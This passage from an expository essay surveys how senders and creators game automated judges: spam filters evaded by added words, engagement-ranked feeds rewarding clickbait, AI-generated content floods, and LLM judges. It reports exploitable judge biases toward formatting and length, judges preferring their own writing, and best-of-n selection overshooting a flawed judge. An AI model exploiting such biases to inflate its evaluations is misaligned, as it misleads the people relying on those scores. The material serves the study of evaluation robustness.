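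The more accurate filter gave some words very large weights, which helped on ordinary mail but gave the sender more to exploit. But adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, probably because spammers had already overused them.

Lowd and Meek then simulated senders who added up to 100 words to each message. The naive Bayes filter blocked 63% to 87% less spam than before, and the maximum entropy filter blocked over 99% less. After retraining on a further 5,000 messages, including the altered spam, both filters blocked about as much as they had originally.

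The recovery is impressive, but the simulated senders kept using the old words after the filters had changed. Lowd and Meek call the experiment preliminary and say that retraining works only if it is faster than the search for new words. They think a sender could reasonably use 100,000 test messages in that search to get ten million past a filter, but that even 10,000 might be too many for a filter that protects 1,000 accounts. Senders therefore have more reason to study a widely used judge.

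Retraining also needs labels, and users mislabel some messages, by accident or on purpose. Lowd and Meek give this as one reason for setting their filters to block 10% of the mail labelled legitimate. They considered randomizing the filter's answers, but a sender can average out the noise with more test messages, and the randomness adds errors.

Real spam changed more unevenly than the experiment suggests. Pu and Webb (2006) tracked how often spam triggered each of 495 tests in SpamAssassin, a free filter that gives messages points for suspicious features. *Spam Construction Trends* (Irwin and Friedman, 2008) reports that, by the end of Pu and Webb's study, 236 features had died out or nearly so, 64 had persisted, and 195 had followed no simple pattern. In their own smaller collection, Irwin and Friedman classed 51% of the features as extinct and 31% as persistent, but they used their own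 definitions because Pu and Webb had not published theirs.

In *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution* (2010), Guerra, Guedes and colleagues ran six SpamAssassin releases on 2.2 million spam messages from 1998 to 2010. The 2007 release was the best of the six for more than 65% of the spam from 2006, but for less than 30% of the spam from 2007. This drop doesn't prove that spammers were reacting to the filter. Developers write rules from spam they have already seen, so the rules would go out of date even if spam changed at random.

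The evidence from individual tricks is mixed. One way of hiding words with web-page formatting became rarer after SpamAssassin began to detect it, while illegal characters in subject lines became briefly less common and then more common. By 2010, spam that the 2007 release of SpamAssassin caught best was increasing again. Guerra and colleagues suggest that spammers had noticed that the newest release detected it poorly. That would resemble the cycle in Dalvi and colleagues' simulation. Retraining a filter only on recent mail could therefore let an old trick work again.

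### Making text harder to disguise

Retraining fixes a judge's faults after senders have found them, while a more robust text model is meant to prevent a whole class of faults in advance. Google's RETVec converts words into numbers that change little when somebody misspells the words or swaps in similar-looking characters. In a 2023 post on Google's security blog, Bursztein and Zhang reported that using it in Gmail's spam classifier raised the detection rate by 38% and lowered the false alarm rate by 19.4%.

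A single change rarely reduces both kinds of error. But the post compares RETVec only with the component it replaced, and doesn't report how much more spam Gmail stopped overall. RETVec also offers no special protection against spam written in ordinary, correctly spelled words.

Such spam has become easy to produce. In *Do Spammers Dream of Electric Sheep?*, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied malicious email caught by the security company Barracuda. They estimated that by April 2025 language models wrote about 51% of the spam and about 14% of the emails that impersonate a colleague or executive to get money. To measure how often their detectors raised false alarms, they tested them on messages from before ChatGPT's release, which people had presumably written.

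The estimate covers only email that Barracuda caught, so it doesn't show that machine-written spam gets through more often. But varied wording has become easier to produce. In 2005, Lowd and Meek considered detecting added words by looking for lists of unrelated words, but rejected the idea because a sender could use a language model to turn the list into sentences. A filter that depends on clumsy wording has lost much of its evidence, while sending addresses, links and payment accounts are no easier to get than before.

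### Raising the sender's costs

Other defences leave the judge unchanged and change the other terms in the break-even formula. *Sender authentication* lets a receiving server check that a message really comes from the domain it names. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts to authenticate them, offer one-click unsubscribing from marketing mail and keep spam reports below 0.3% of the messages delivered to inboxes.

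Google later reported that Gmail users were receiving 65% fewer unauthenticated messages. This figure measures compliance, and spam may have fallen by much less, since a spammer can buy a domain and authenticate it. But complaints then count against that domain, and the spammer has to replace it and build a new reputation. Authentication therefore hinders spammers only to the extent that new domains are expensive or slow to establish.

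Blocking payments reduces the profit from each sale. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), Levchenko and colleagues bought goods advertised in spam and traced the payments. Three banks handled the payments for 95% of the spam-advertised pharmaceuticals, replica goods and software in their study. If those banks dropped the merchants, the sellers would earn nothing until they found another bank, even if their messages reached every inbox. There are far fewer willing banks than ways to reword an email.

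Having banks refuse payments only works against spam that sells something by card. Two of the campaigns that Kanich and colleagues measured spread Storm itself by persuading people to run a program, which involved no payment that a bank could refuse. One succeeded about once in every 265,000 messages and the other about once in every 178,000, both far more often than the pharmacy made a sale.

Postage would raise the cost of every message. At the conversion rate in *Spamalytics*, a charge of one cent per message would be about 2,500 times the pharmacy campaign's break-even cost. But Laurie and Clayton (2004), in *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not To Work*, calculate that it would cost the world's email users $91 billion a year. A voluntary charge avoids that problem, but spammers would not pay it. CAUCE's *This Decade in Spam 2006* records one such plan, under which AOL would charge businesses $2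 to $3 per 1,000 messages for certified delivery.

In 1992 Dwork and Naor proposed *computational postage*, also known as proof of work. The sender's computer has to solve a puzzle for each message, which takes negligible computation for one email but a great deal for millions. Laurie and Clayton objected that spammers use other people's computers, so a puzzle hard enough to stop them would also stop many legitimate senders.

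In the Storm botnet, the researchers saw 75,869 hijacked computers receive instructions to send about 469 million messages. If each message required a ten-second puzzle, each machine would need about 17 hours of computing, and the owners would pay for it. With the same puzzle, a charity with one computer and a million subscribers would need almost four months to send a single newsletter.

In a mailing-list discussion, Laurie (2004) concluded only that proof of work "cannot be a complete solution in itself". Gardner-Stephen's *Escalating The War On SPAM Through Practical PoW Exchange* proposes giving puzzles only to senders whose messages a filter already flags as suspicious. That would spare most legitimate senders, but a message that got past the filter would also avoid the puzzle, so the scheme would still depend on the filter's accuracy.

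Some content platforms cap the number of attempts directly. STOC, a leading theoretical computer science conference with human reviewers, also does this, limiting each author to five submissions for 2027. In *STOC 2027: Explaining the New Policies* (2026), its program committee says that AI has made it much easier to write papers on important problems without understanding them. Submissions are public and carry their authors' names, and each needs a video of an author explaining the work.

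The conference's public list still showed 1,665 submissions in November 2026, up from about 800. There might have been more without the cap, but a limit per author doesn't stop the number of authors from growing. It does stop one person from submitting hundreds of papers in the hope that reviewers misjudge a few. A limit of five descriptions per outside seller would give the shop the same protection only if sellers couldn't easily open second accounts.

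## Recommender systems and content made to be ranked

A spam filter judges each message separately, but a feed has room for only a few posts at a time, so creators compete for places. Most creators are strategic generators, since they can see how many views each post gets and plan the next one accordingly. Unlike spammers, they are usually welcome on the platform, and many receive a share of its advertising revenue.

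### How a feed ranks posts

The judge in a feed is a *recommender system*, a set of models that predict what a particular user would do with each available post. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) reports that in April 2023 Twitter's system predicted ten kinds of engagement, including retweeting, replying and lingering on a tweet for at least two minutes. TikTok's system reportedly predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment.

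The platform then combines the predictions into one score, typically by giving each action a weight:

score = Σ weight of action × predicted probability of action

According to internal documents that the *Wall Street Journal* described in 2021, Facebook's weights in 2018 included 1 point for a like, 5 for a plain reshare and 30 for a substantial comment. Here are two posts scored with those weights and some invented probabilities:

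| Post | Like | Reshare | Substantial comment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holiday photo | 10% | 1% | 0.2% | 0.21 |
| Provocative opinion | 4% | 1% | 2% | 0.69 |

The opinion post scores more than three times as high, although fewer than half as many people would like it. The judge overrates it because a furious comment counts as much as a delighted one. More accurate predictions wouldn't help, since all of these predictions could already be exactly right.

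If provocative posts get more views, the people who post them notice, and other creators can see the view counts and copy the format. When thousands of people copy whatever did well last week, the result is repeated selection, even if none of them knows the ranking model's weights or understands how it works. A share of the advertising revenue gives them another reason to copy.

Platforms can also use exposure to reward creators. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2026) models a platform funded by advertising. In the model, the most profitable algorithm recommends some content that viewers would be better off skipping, because the attention encourages creators to produce more.

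### Two effects of a ranking change

When a platform changes its ranking, the feed first shows a different selection of existing posts. Creators then change what they make. Suppose 10% of new posts are angry, and a new rule multiplies the odds that a post in the feed is angry by 2.25. Angry posts then fill 20% of the feed. If creators respond by making 20% of their posts angry, angry posts fill 36% of the feed under the same rule.

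An A/B test usually measures only the first effect. If 1% of users get the new rule, creators' view counts hardly change, so creators have little reason to adapt. A later comparison with a chronological feed would also understate the total effect, because by then 20% of the posts in the chronological feed would be angry. The comparison would show a difference of 16 percentage points, although the rule had added 26.

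Rankings can also respond to what earlier users chose. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) tests such rankings in a controlled experiment. Combining personalized rankings with a reward for engagement increased polarization and the consumption of ideologically extreme content.

### A model of competing creators

Researchers study how creators adapt by using games in which each creator considers the ranking when deciding what to make. Hron and Krauth (2022) call theirs an *exposure game* in *Modeling Content Creator Incentives on Algorithm-Curated Platforms*, and propose solving it numerically before a platform launches a new algorithm. They tried this with data from MovieLens, a film-rating site, and the music service LastFM, and found that the diversity of creators' content depended strongly on how much the algorithm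 explored beyond its top choices.

Jagadeesan, Garg and Steinhardt (2022), in *Supply-Side Equilibria in Recommender Systems*, ask when creators will specialise in different kinds of content. Specialisation can weaken competition and let creators make a profit. These models don't include tricks that raise the score while making content worse for users.

Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024), in *Clickbait vs. Quality*, add such tricks. Each creator chooses a level of quality and a level of tricks, such as sensational headlines. A simple case has two creators and identical viewers:

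engagement = quality + tricks

viewer's benefit = 1 + quality − tricks

creator's cost = quality + γ × tricks

A post made with no effort gives viewers a benefit of 1, and viewers won't look at a post whose benefit to them is below zero. Tricks take γ times as much effort as quality, where γ is between 0 and 1. The feed shows the post with more engagement, and its creator receives a payoff of 1.

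If tricks take no effort (γ = 0), each creator adds them until the viewer is about to leave, which means tricks = 1 + quality. Only quality then takes effort. Neither creator can settle on a fixed level of quality, because the other could win by going slightly higher, so both must vary it unpredictably.

They reach an equilibrium when the chance of winning with any level of quality equals its cost. A post with quality 0.3 costs 0.3, so it has to beat the rival 30% of the time. This means that quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the better of two such posts has an average quality of 2/3. The same reasoning gives the other rows of this table:

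| How the feed ranks | Quality shown | Tricks shown | Viewer's benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement, with free tricks | 0.67 | 1.67 | 0 |
| By engagement, with tricks at half the price of quality | 0.14 | 1.06 | 0.08 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 1.67 |
| At random | 0 | 0 | 1 |

When tricks take creators no effort, ranking by engagement produces as much quality as ranking by quality itself, but the tricks cancel out the whole benefit to viewers. A random feed gives creators no reason to use tricks or make any effort. Immorlica and colleagues prove that it is still always better for identical viewers if they get some value from effortless posts. When viewers differ in how well they tolerate tricks, either the random feed or the engagement-ranked one can be better.

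They also prove that when viewers are identical, making tricks take more effort lowers the average quality of what they see, because creators have to put more of their effort into tricks. They suggest that platforms could improve quality by publishing their ranking metrics, which would make gaming easier. But following this advice could leave users less satisfied even if the content improves. In the example above, letting creators use tricks with no effort raises quality from 0.14 to 0.67 but lowers the viewer's benefit from 0.08 to zero.

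Even a platform that cares only about engagement might get more of it by ranking on quality. If the platform ranks on engagement and viewers' tolerance for tricks varies widely, each creator aims at a small group and invests little, so total engagement can be lower than it would be under quality ranking. But platforms can't observe quality directly.

The model predicts that posts with more tricks also have higher quality. Immorlica and colleagues checked this against ratings of tweets by 1,730 people, using the author's anger as a measure of tricks and the number of likes as a measure of quality. The correlation was 0.13 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.09 in the chronological one. This support is weak because likes are a form of engagement, and anger may attract them. The model also assumes that viewers can judge a post before opening it. Clickbait works because they often can't, so the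 real losses could be larger.

### Twitter's ranking compared with two alternatives

Milli and colleagues measured how Twitter's algorithm selected from existing tweets. In February 2023, they recruited 806 American users through an online work platform. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each person's engagement-ranked feed, and the researchers also retrieved the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then answered questions about all the tweets in random order.

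The table shows how the engagement-ranked tweets differed from the chronological ones, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anger expressed by the author, political tweets only | +0.75 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's feelings about the other political side | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see such tweets | +0.06 |
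| Reader wants to see such tweets, political tweets only | −0.18 |

In Twitter's own A/B tests, people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-ranked feed. Time spent was therefore a poor guide to whether people wanted the political tweets that feed showed them.

Milli and colleagues then built a third feed from the same tweets. They scored each tweet 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, −1 if not, and 0 if indifferent. The feed consisted of the ten highest-scoring tweets. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility than the engagement-ranked feed, but mainly because it had fewer tweets from the other political side. Hostility towards that side hardly changed. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without such hostility, the hostility fell considerably, and people did not see more tweets from their own side.

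This part of the study was exploratory, and there were only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of them already selected for engagement. The participants were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. The study also could not measure how much authors had already adapted to the ranking, so it may have understated the algorithm's full effect.

In a larger field experiment, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative ranking algorithms on 9,386 social media users, recruited between July and October 2024. Four of the algorithms aimed to reduce polarization and the fifth to increase knowledge of the news. Of ten main outcomes, polarization, positive experiences on the platform and active time showed statistically significant effects. Polarization fell without a loss of engagement.

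Earlier experiments on Facebook and Instagram by Guess and colleagues (2023) found no significant effect of the ranking algorithm on polarization over up to three months. Milli and colleagues point out that those experiments also left out how ranking influences what people post. Even 9,386 users are too few to change the incentives of creators on a large platform.

### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

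YouTube changed its target in 2012, when it began to rank videos by how long people would watch and not just by whether they would click. Suppose a misleading thumbnail gets a 20% click rate but viewers leave after half a minute, while an honest one gets 5% and viewers stay for eight minutes. The expected watch times are

0.20 × 0.5 = 0.1 minutes

0.05 × 8 = 0.4 minutes

Ranking by clicks puts the misleading video above the honest one, and ranking by watch time reverses the order. Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016), in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, describe how a later version of the system predicted watch time. They trained a network to predict clicks but weighted each clicked video by how long the user had watched it, so that the predicted odds roughly matched the expected watch time.

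Cristos Goodrow, a YouTube executive, wrote in *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021) that views immediately fell by 20% after the change. The drop is consistent with many of the lost clicks having been of little value to viewers, but it doesn't by itself show that viewers were happier, because clicks would probably fall after any change to a different target.

Creators could respond to the new target by making better videos or by stretching the same material. Longer videos could also earn more, because YouTube allowed mid-video advertising breaks only in videos of at least ten minutes, a minimum it lowered to eight in 2020. YouTube has not published data showing how much of the improvement remained after creators responded.

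Goodrow explains that YouTube next began surveying people about videos they had watched, and that it counts the time as "valued" only if they give four or five stars. Few people respond, so another model predicts how everyone else would have answered. Creators don't see individual answers, which makes this target harder to game than watch time, but the model that fills in the missing answers can have its own faults. *YouTube's AI slop purge is punishing the human creators* (Constantin, June 2026) reported that YouTube was also testing viewer surveys to identify *AI slop*, low-quality AI-made content produced mainly to collect views.

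In August 2026 YouTube announced a new way of counting views, and creators feared that it would bring a surge of AI slop, according to *YouTubers worry that a new policy will lead to more AI slop* (Mendez, 2026).

### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018 Facebook announced that its feed would favour posts that led to conversations between people, which it called "meaningful social interactions". The point system described above was part of this change. Facebook hoped to improve users' well-being by replacing passive viewing with contact between friends and family.

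Most of what outsiders know about the results comes from internal documents that Frances Haugen, a former employee, disclosed in 2021. In one, Facebook researchers reported that a Polish political party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had led it to increase its share of negative posts from 50% to 80%. This is direct testimony about adaptation, but one team's estimate of its own behaviour doesn't show how much political posts changed overall.

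Facebook repeatedly revised the weights. The *Washington Post* traced the changes for the angry-face reaction in 2021, again from internal documents. The last column applies the weights to a post with 100 likes and 100 angry reactions:

| Date | Points for an angry reaction | Total points |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 5 | 600 |
| 2018 | 4 | 500 |
| Early 2020 | 1.5 | 250 |
| September 2020 | 0 | 100 |

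After the last change, Facebook's data scientists found that users saw less misinformation and less disturbing or violent content, and were as active as before. That suggests the platform could have made the change years earlier with little loss of user activity. But the documents don't include a long-term comparison that would show whether creators found other ways to profit from anger, such as provoking comments.

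### The flood of AI-made content

Generative models let one person try far more posts than before and repeat whatever the feed ranks highly. *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (DiResta and Goldstein, 2024) examined 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI-generated images. The images received hundreds of millions of engagements. One post was among Facebook's 20 most viewed in the third quarter of 2023, with 40 million views.

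Facebook's feed showed the images to people who didn't follow the pages, and some commenters didn't seem to realise the images were computer-generated. DiResta and Goldstein chose pages that posted many such images, so their study shows that the method can work but not how often it fails.

*Büntetni kezdi a YouTube az értéktelen AI-videókat* (Dömös, 2026) reports that the video-software company Kapwing examined 15,000 of the most popular YouTube channels in late 2025 and found 278 that published only AI-generated videos. Those channels had 63 billion views in total, and Kapwing estimated that they earned about $117 million a year. Kapwing found that AI slop made up more than 20% of what YouTube's algorithm showed new viewers. This survey also can't show a new AI channel's chances of success, because it sampled only the most popular channels and so left out the AI channels that nobody watched.

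Music streaming provides better figures on how much generated content is uploaded. The streaming service Deezer received nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day in 2026 (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*), up from about 10,000 in January 2025. These tracks first passed half of all daily uploads in July 2026 (Belfiore, 2026, *Deezer : plus de la moitié des titres soumis chaque jour*). They account for only 1% to 3% of streams, and Deezer found that up to 85% of those streams were fraudulent in 2025. If 85% are still fraudulent, genuine listening to AI tracks makes up about 0.15% to 0.45% of all streams.

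Most of these tracks therefore succeed because their uploaders fake the evidence of popularity, not because they appeal to listeners or suit the recommender. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Michael Smith with using automated accounts to play hundreds of thousands of AI-generated songs and collecting more than $10 million in royalties. According to the indictment, he had calculated in 2017 that his accounts could produce 661,440 streams a day. Spread over 100 songs, that would be more than 6,600 daily streams per song, which might attract attention, but over 100,000 songs it would be fewer than seven. Generating songs in bulk helped the scheme, even if nobody liked the music, because it let him spread the streams thinly.

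Some AI tracks do reach real listeners. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that of more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer from other services in October 2026, nearly 57% already had at least one AI track in their libraries. In the accompanying survey, 74% of streaming users thought their playlists contained none. But AI music could still be a very small share of the libraries. If every library held 500 tracks and AI tracks were spread evenly, the 57% figure would require only one track in 600 to be AI.

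### Demotion

Platforms can respond to unwanted content by ranking it lower. In January 2019 YouTube said it would recommend fewer "borderline" videos, such as those promoting conspiracy theories. By December it reported that Americans were spending 70% less time watching recommended videos of this kind from channels they didn't subscribe to.

In *A Longitudinal Analysis of YouTube's Promotion of Conspiracy Videos*, Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) independently measured how often YouTube recommended conspiracy videos. They collected the recommendations shown beside videos from more than a thousand popular channels and used a classifier to find conspiracy videos. Recommendations of these videos fell until about May 2019, then partly recovered, and ended around 40% below their level at the time of the announcement. The recovery could mean that creators had adapted, but it could also reflect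 changes in the news or in YouTube's rules.

Google has published less about Search. In March 2024 it introduced a policy against *scaled content abuse*, which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate rankings, whether people or machines write them. Google later said its changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%. It did not publish the data behind that figure, so outsiders can't tell whether the reduction lasted.

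### Labels and removal from recommendations

Deezer uses its own detector to label AI-generated albums, while Spotify asks artists to disclose their use of AI (Carman, 2026, *Spotify asks artists to disclose whether they're humans or AI*). Spotify also gives AI-generated artists "AI Persona" badges and keeps their music out of recommended playlists (Stereogum, 2026, *Spotify Rolls Out AI Persona Badges*). Disclosure can help honest artists and their listeners, but someone uploading tracks for fraud has little reason to be truthful.

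A detector doesn't depend on uploaders' honesty, but it is another learned judge that they can test. Researchers at Deezer reported 99.8% accuracy in *AI-Generated Music Detection and Its Challenges* (2025), and warned that altered audio and unfamiliar generators could cause problems. Deezer now says its detector generalizes better to new generators. The company has not published how many tracks evade detection, which would be hard to measure because nobody has a complete list of AI tracks.

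Labels also identify a track's origin rather than its quality. In Deezer's 2025 survey, 97% of people failed to distinguish AI songs from a human one in a blind test. Labels are still useful to the many listeners who care about origin. In 2026, 80% of respondents wanted labels on fully AI-generated and AI-assisted music, and 41% of streaming users wanted to be able to filter out fully AI-generated music.

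Deezer goes further and does not recommend the AI tracks it detects. By August 2026 it had removed more than 42 million from its recommendations, but uploads kept growing. Uploaders may not care much about a single service's rules, because a music distributor can send the same track to many services at once. Deezer's policy may still protect its listeners, who encounter fewer of the tracks, but there is no public comparison with a similar service that kept recommending them.

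Spotify's numbers are harder to interpret. McNeal (2026) reports in *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* that Spotify said in October 2026 it had removed more than 50 million AI slop and spam tracks from recommendations over the past year, and more than 75 million spam tracks from the service altogether. Holt (2026) notes in *Spotify is dancing around its AI 'slop and spam' problem* that Spotify hasn't necessarily deleted the 50 million. TechSpot's *Spotify is deleting millions of AI-generated music tracks to fend off spammers* describes the 75 million as AI-generated and says Spotify removed them in 2025. Spotify had already given the same number for spam tracks in September 2025. These totals show the scale of Spotify's effort, but not how much spam it missed or whether that amount is falling.

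### Payment, deletion and upload limits

Cutting payments gives creators a reason to stop producing content as well as to disguise it. On December 4, 2026, YouTube said it was excluding fully AI-generated tracks from its music subscription payouts (Diab, 2026, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music*). A week earlier, the music service Tidal had announced a ban on AI music, according to Kotzer (2026, *YouTube Reportedly Planning To Demonetize AI-Generated Music*).

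These measures are too recent to show how creators will adapt. They could, for example, add a little human singing so that a track is no longer "fully" AI-generated. Hutchinson (2026), in *YouTube demonetizes AI-generated music*, expects the rule to raise more questions about where YouTube draws that line.

YouTube tightened its payment rules for videos in July 2026. According to TechNews' *YouTube 嚴打「內容農場」* (2026), a channel can't earn advertising revenue if it mass-uploads low-quality repetitive videos, emotionally manipulative ones, or ones in which AI characters discuss sensitive topics. The rules target the format and quantity of videos as well as the use of AI, but someone still has to decide what counts as repetitive or manipulative.

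Spotify had already stopped paying royalties on tracks with fewer than 1,000 streams in a year, which removes the income from uploading many songs that almost nobody plays. The rule would not have stopped Smith's plan, because 661,440 streams a day spread evenly over 100,000 songs would give each about 2,400 a year. Blocking that kind of fraud requires detecting the fake listeners, and Deezer does not pay royalties on streams it identifies as fraudulent.

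Platforms can also delete content or close accounts. Constantin reports that YouTube terminated 16 channels with 4.7 billion views, about 7% of the views Kapwing had counted on AI-only channels. Human creators who never show their faces said the wider crackdown penalized them too. In July 2026, Deezer announced plans to delete tracks linked to fraud or unplayed for several months. Deleting unplayed tracks saves storage but does little for listeners, who would never have found them.

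Upload limits reduce the number of attempts regardless of content. In 2023, after an increase in AI-generated titles, Amazon limited authors on its self-publishing service to three new books a day. One account can still publish more than 1,000 books a year, and Amazon has not published data on whether the limit reduced the number of poor books that customers see.

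## Language models as judges

An LLM judge takes much less work to set up than a spam filter or a feed's ranking model, because a written prompt replaces thousands of labelled examples. But its faults come from the language model's general training, which the company using the model knows little about. Other companies that use the same model get much the same faults, so a kind of text that does well with one company's judge will often do well with another's.

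### How an LLM judge grades

*Replacing Judges with Juries* (Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways for a language model to judge answers. In single grading, the judge sees one answer and scores it. In reference-based grading, it also sees a correct answer and decides whether the two match. In pairwise grading, it sees two answers and picks the better one.

Some judges favour whichever candidate comes first. Raina, Liusie and Gales (2024), in *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?*, therefore present each pair in both orders and average the results:

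P(A beats B) = ½ × (P(judge picks A when A is first) + P(judge picks A when A is second))

If the judge picks A 80% of the time when A comes first and 40% when it comes second, A's average is 60%. A candidate's score is its average result against all the others. For the shop's 100 drafts of one description, this takes 9,900 comparisons, because each of the 4,950 pairs needs two, one in each order. A knockout tournament needs only 99 comparisons, but a single wrong verdict can eliminate the best draft.

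Single grading needs only 100 calls to the judge, but it produces many ties. If the model's software provides the probability of each possible mark, an average weighted by those probabilities can break some of the ties. For example, a 60% chance of an 8 and a 40% chance of a 9 gives 8.4.

### Position, length and style

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, measured biases using pairs of answers that deserved a tie. The bias is the share of verdicts for one kind of answer minus the share against it, so 0 means no preference and 1 means the judge always chose that kind. "Formatted" answers use Markdown for headings, bullet points and bold text.

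| Judge | Formatted over plain | Longer over shorter |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

The newest of these models date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently. Every judge except GPT-4o chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it only 57% of the time on a sample of 30 pairs. Some preference for formatted text could be justified, since people may find it easier to read.

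Position bias was at most 0.04 for all five judges, much less than earlier studies had found. But *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) reports that judges of combined text and images still vary widely in how often reversing the order of the answers changes their verdict. An average bias near zero can also hide many reversals if some favour the first answer and others the second. When Soumik asked Claude Sonnet 4 to judge each pair in both orders and counted disagreements as ties, 32.8% of its verdicts on one benchmark were ties.

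The style bias matters most for best-of-n because formatting is common. Suppose 10% of the shop's drafts use headings and bullet points, which add one standard deviation to a draft's score without improving its quality, and the judge is otherwise perfect. With 100 drafts, a formatted one then wins about 53% of the time. Even a small test of the judge could reveal this bias, but only if someone compared formatted and plain drafts.

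### Judges that favour their own writing

It is hard to measure whether a model favours its own text. As *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out, a model may choose its own answer simply because that answer is better.

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tried to separate the two explanations. They had several models rewrite only the opening summaries of 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were widely used. Each model then chose between its own summary and the human one. After the researchers adjusted for measurable features of the writing, the major models still chose their own version more often than the human one by 67 to 82 percentage points. With only two options, this means they chose their own about 84% to 91% of the time.

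Preferences between models were less consistent. DeepSeek-V3 favoured its own summaries over those of two other models, but GPT-4o and Llama 3.3-70B showed no consistent preference for their own. Much of the bias may therefore be towards machine-written text in general. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) cites evidence for a related explanation, that judges favour text they find predictable, whoever wrote it.

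In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who wrote their résumé summaries with the employer's model were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own. Applicants can gain this advantage without knowing anything about the judge, because many who choose a popular writing tool will happen to use the same model as the employer. If applicants then copy the résumés that get interviews, the selection repeats.

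The judges in the experiment saw only the summaries, so showing them a full résumé might weaken the effect. For the shop, a preference for the generator's own text would cancel out if one model wrote every draft.

### Agreement within prompts and between prompts

Developers usually check a judge by correlating its scores with trusted ratings across many prompts. Here is an invented example with two products and two drafts for each:

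| Product | Draft | True quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | A | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Kettle | B | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| Wine | C | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| Wine | D | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The correlation between score and quality is 0.92, but the judge scores the worse draft higher for both products. It correctly scores the kettle drafts above the wine drafts, which is *between-prompt* agreement. Best-of-n depends on *within-prompt* agreement, the correlation that remains after subtracting each product's average score and quality, which is −1 here.

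In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg measured both in March 2026 on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena with four answers each. The judge was GPT-5, and the measure of success was

recovery = (quality of judge's picks − quality of random picks) / (quality of best picks − quality of random picks)

The overall correlation was 0.47 and recovery was 21%, but the within-prompt correlation was only 0.27. The judge chose the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for random choice.

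Differences between prompts made up 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference ratings. The within-prompt part therefore contributes

0.27 × √(0.26 × 0.19) ≈ 0.06

to the overall correlation of 0.47. Almost all the rest comes from agreement about which prompts had good answers, which doesn't help to choose among them. The judge also used only about 20 different scores, so two answers to the same prompt often tied.

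Landesberg then compared five judges on 500 of the prompts:

| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

A better judge can make selection far more useful. But the reference ratings came with the data and were only a proxy for quality, so a judge that shared their errors would look better than it was.

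Two common practices can make a judge look better without improving its choices among similar answers. Adding a deliberately bad answer to each prompt raised the overall correlation from 0.47 to 0.82, because the bad answer was easy to detect. Rescaling the scores to match the ratings raised the five judges' overall correlations by about 23% on average but left recovery almost unchanged, because it didn't change the ranking.

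In the test closest to the shop's situation, one generator wrote several answers to each prompt. The overall correlation was 0.70, but recovery was only 2.2%. The test had 24 prompts, too few for a reliable estimate. The shop could run a similar test by having people rank ten drafts for each of a few dozen products.

### How many samples an imperfect judge can support

Halder and Pehlevan (2025), in *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge*, study a simple mathematical model in which answers are numbers. The generator draws answers from a normal distribution. The judge has its own idea of the right answer, which may be wrong, and scores each candidate by how close it comes:

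score = −(answer − judge's target)²

error = (answer − truth)²

Suppose the truth is 1, the generator's answers average 0 with a standard deviation of 1, and the judge's target is 4. Best-of-n then gives these average errors:

| Draws | Average error |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 |
| 5 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 100 | 2.46 |
| No limit | 9.00 |

Selection by the judge helps at first because it moves the chosen answer in the right direction. Past five draws, it starts to move the answer too far, and at 100 draws the chosen answer is worse than a single random one. With unlimited draws, the chosen answer matches the judge's target exactly, so its error depends only on how wrong that target is.

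With a perfect judge, the error in this model eventually falls in proportion to 1/n², so doubling the number of draws cuts it by 75%. Real language models improved much more slowly. In slides for the conference version, Halder and Pehlevan (2026) fitted curves to the error in school mathematics answers selected by a nearly ideal judge. In these fits, doubling the number of draws cut the error by about 12% for one generator and 4% for another.

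More generally, according to the slides, gentle selection helps if higher scores go with smaller errors, but a finite number of draws may be best if answers with unusually high or low scores tend to have larger errors. An ordinary correlation between score and quality can confirm the first condition but doesn't test the second.

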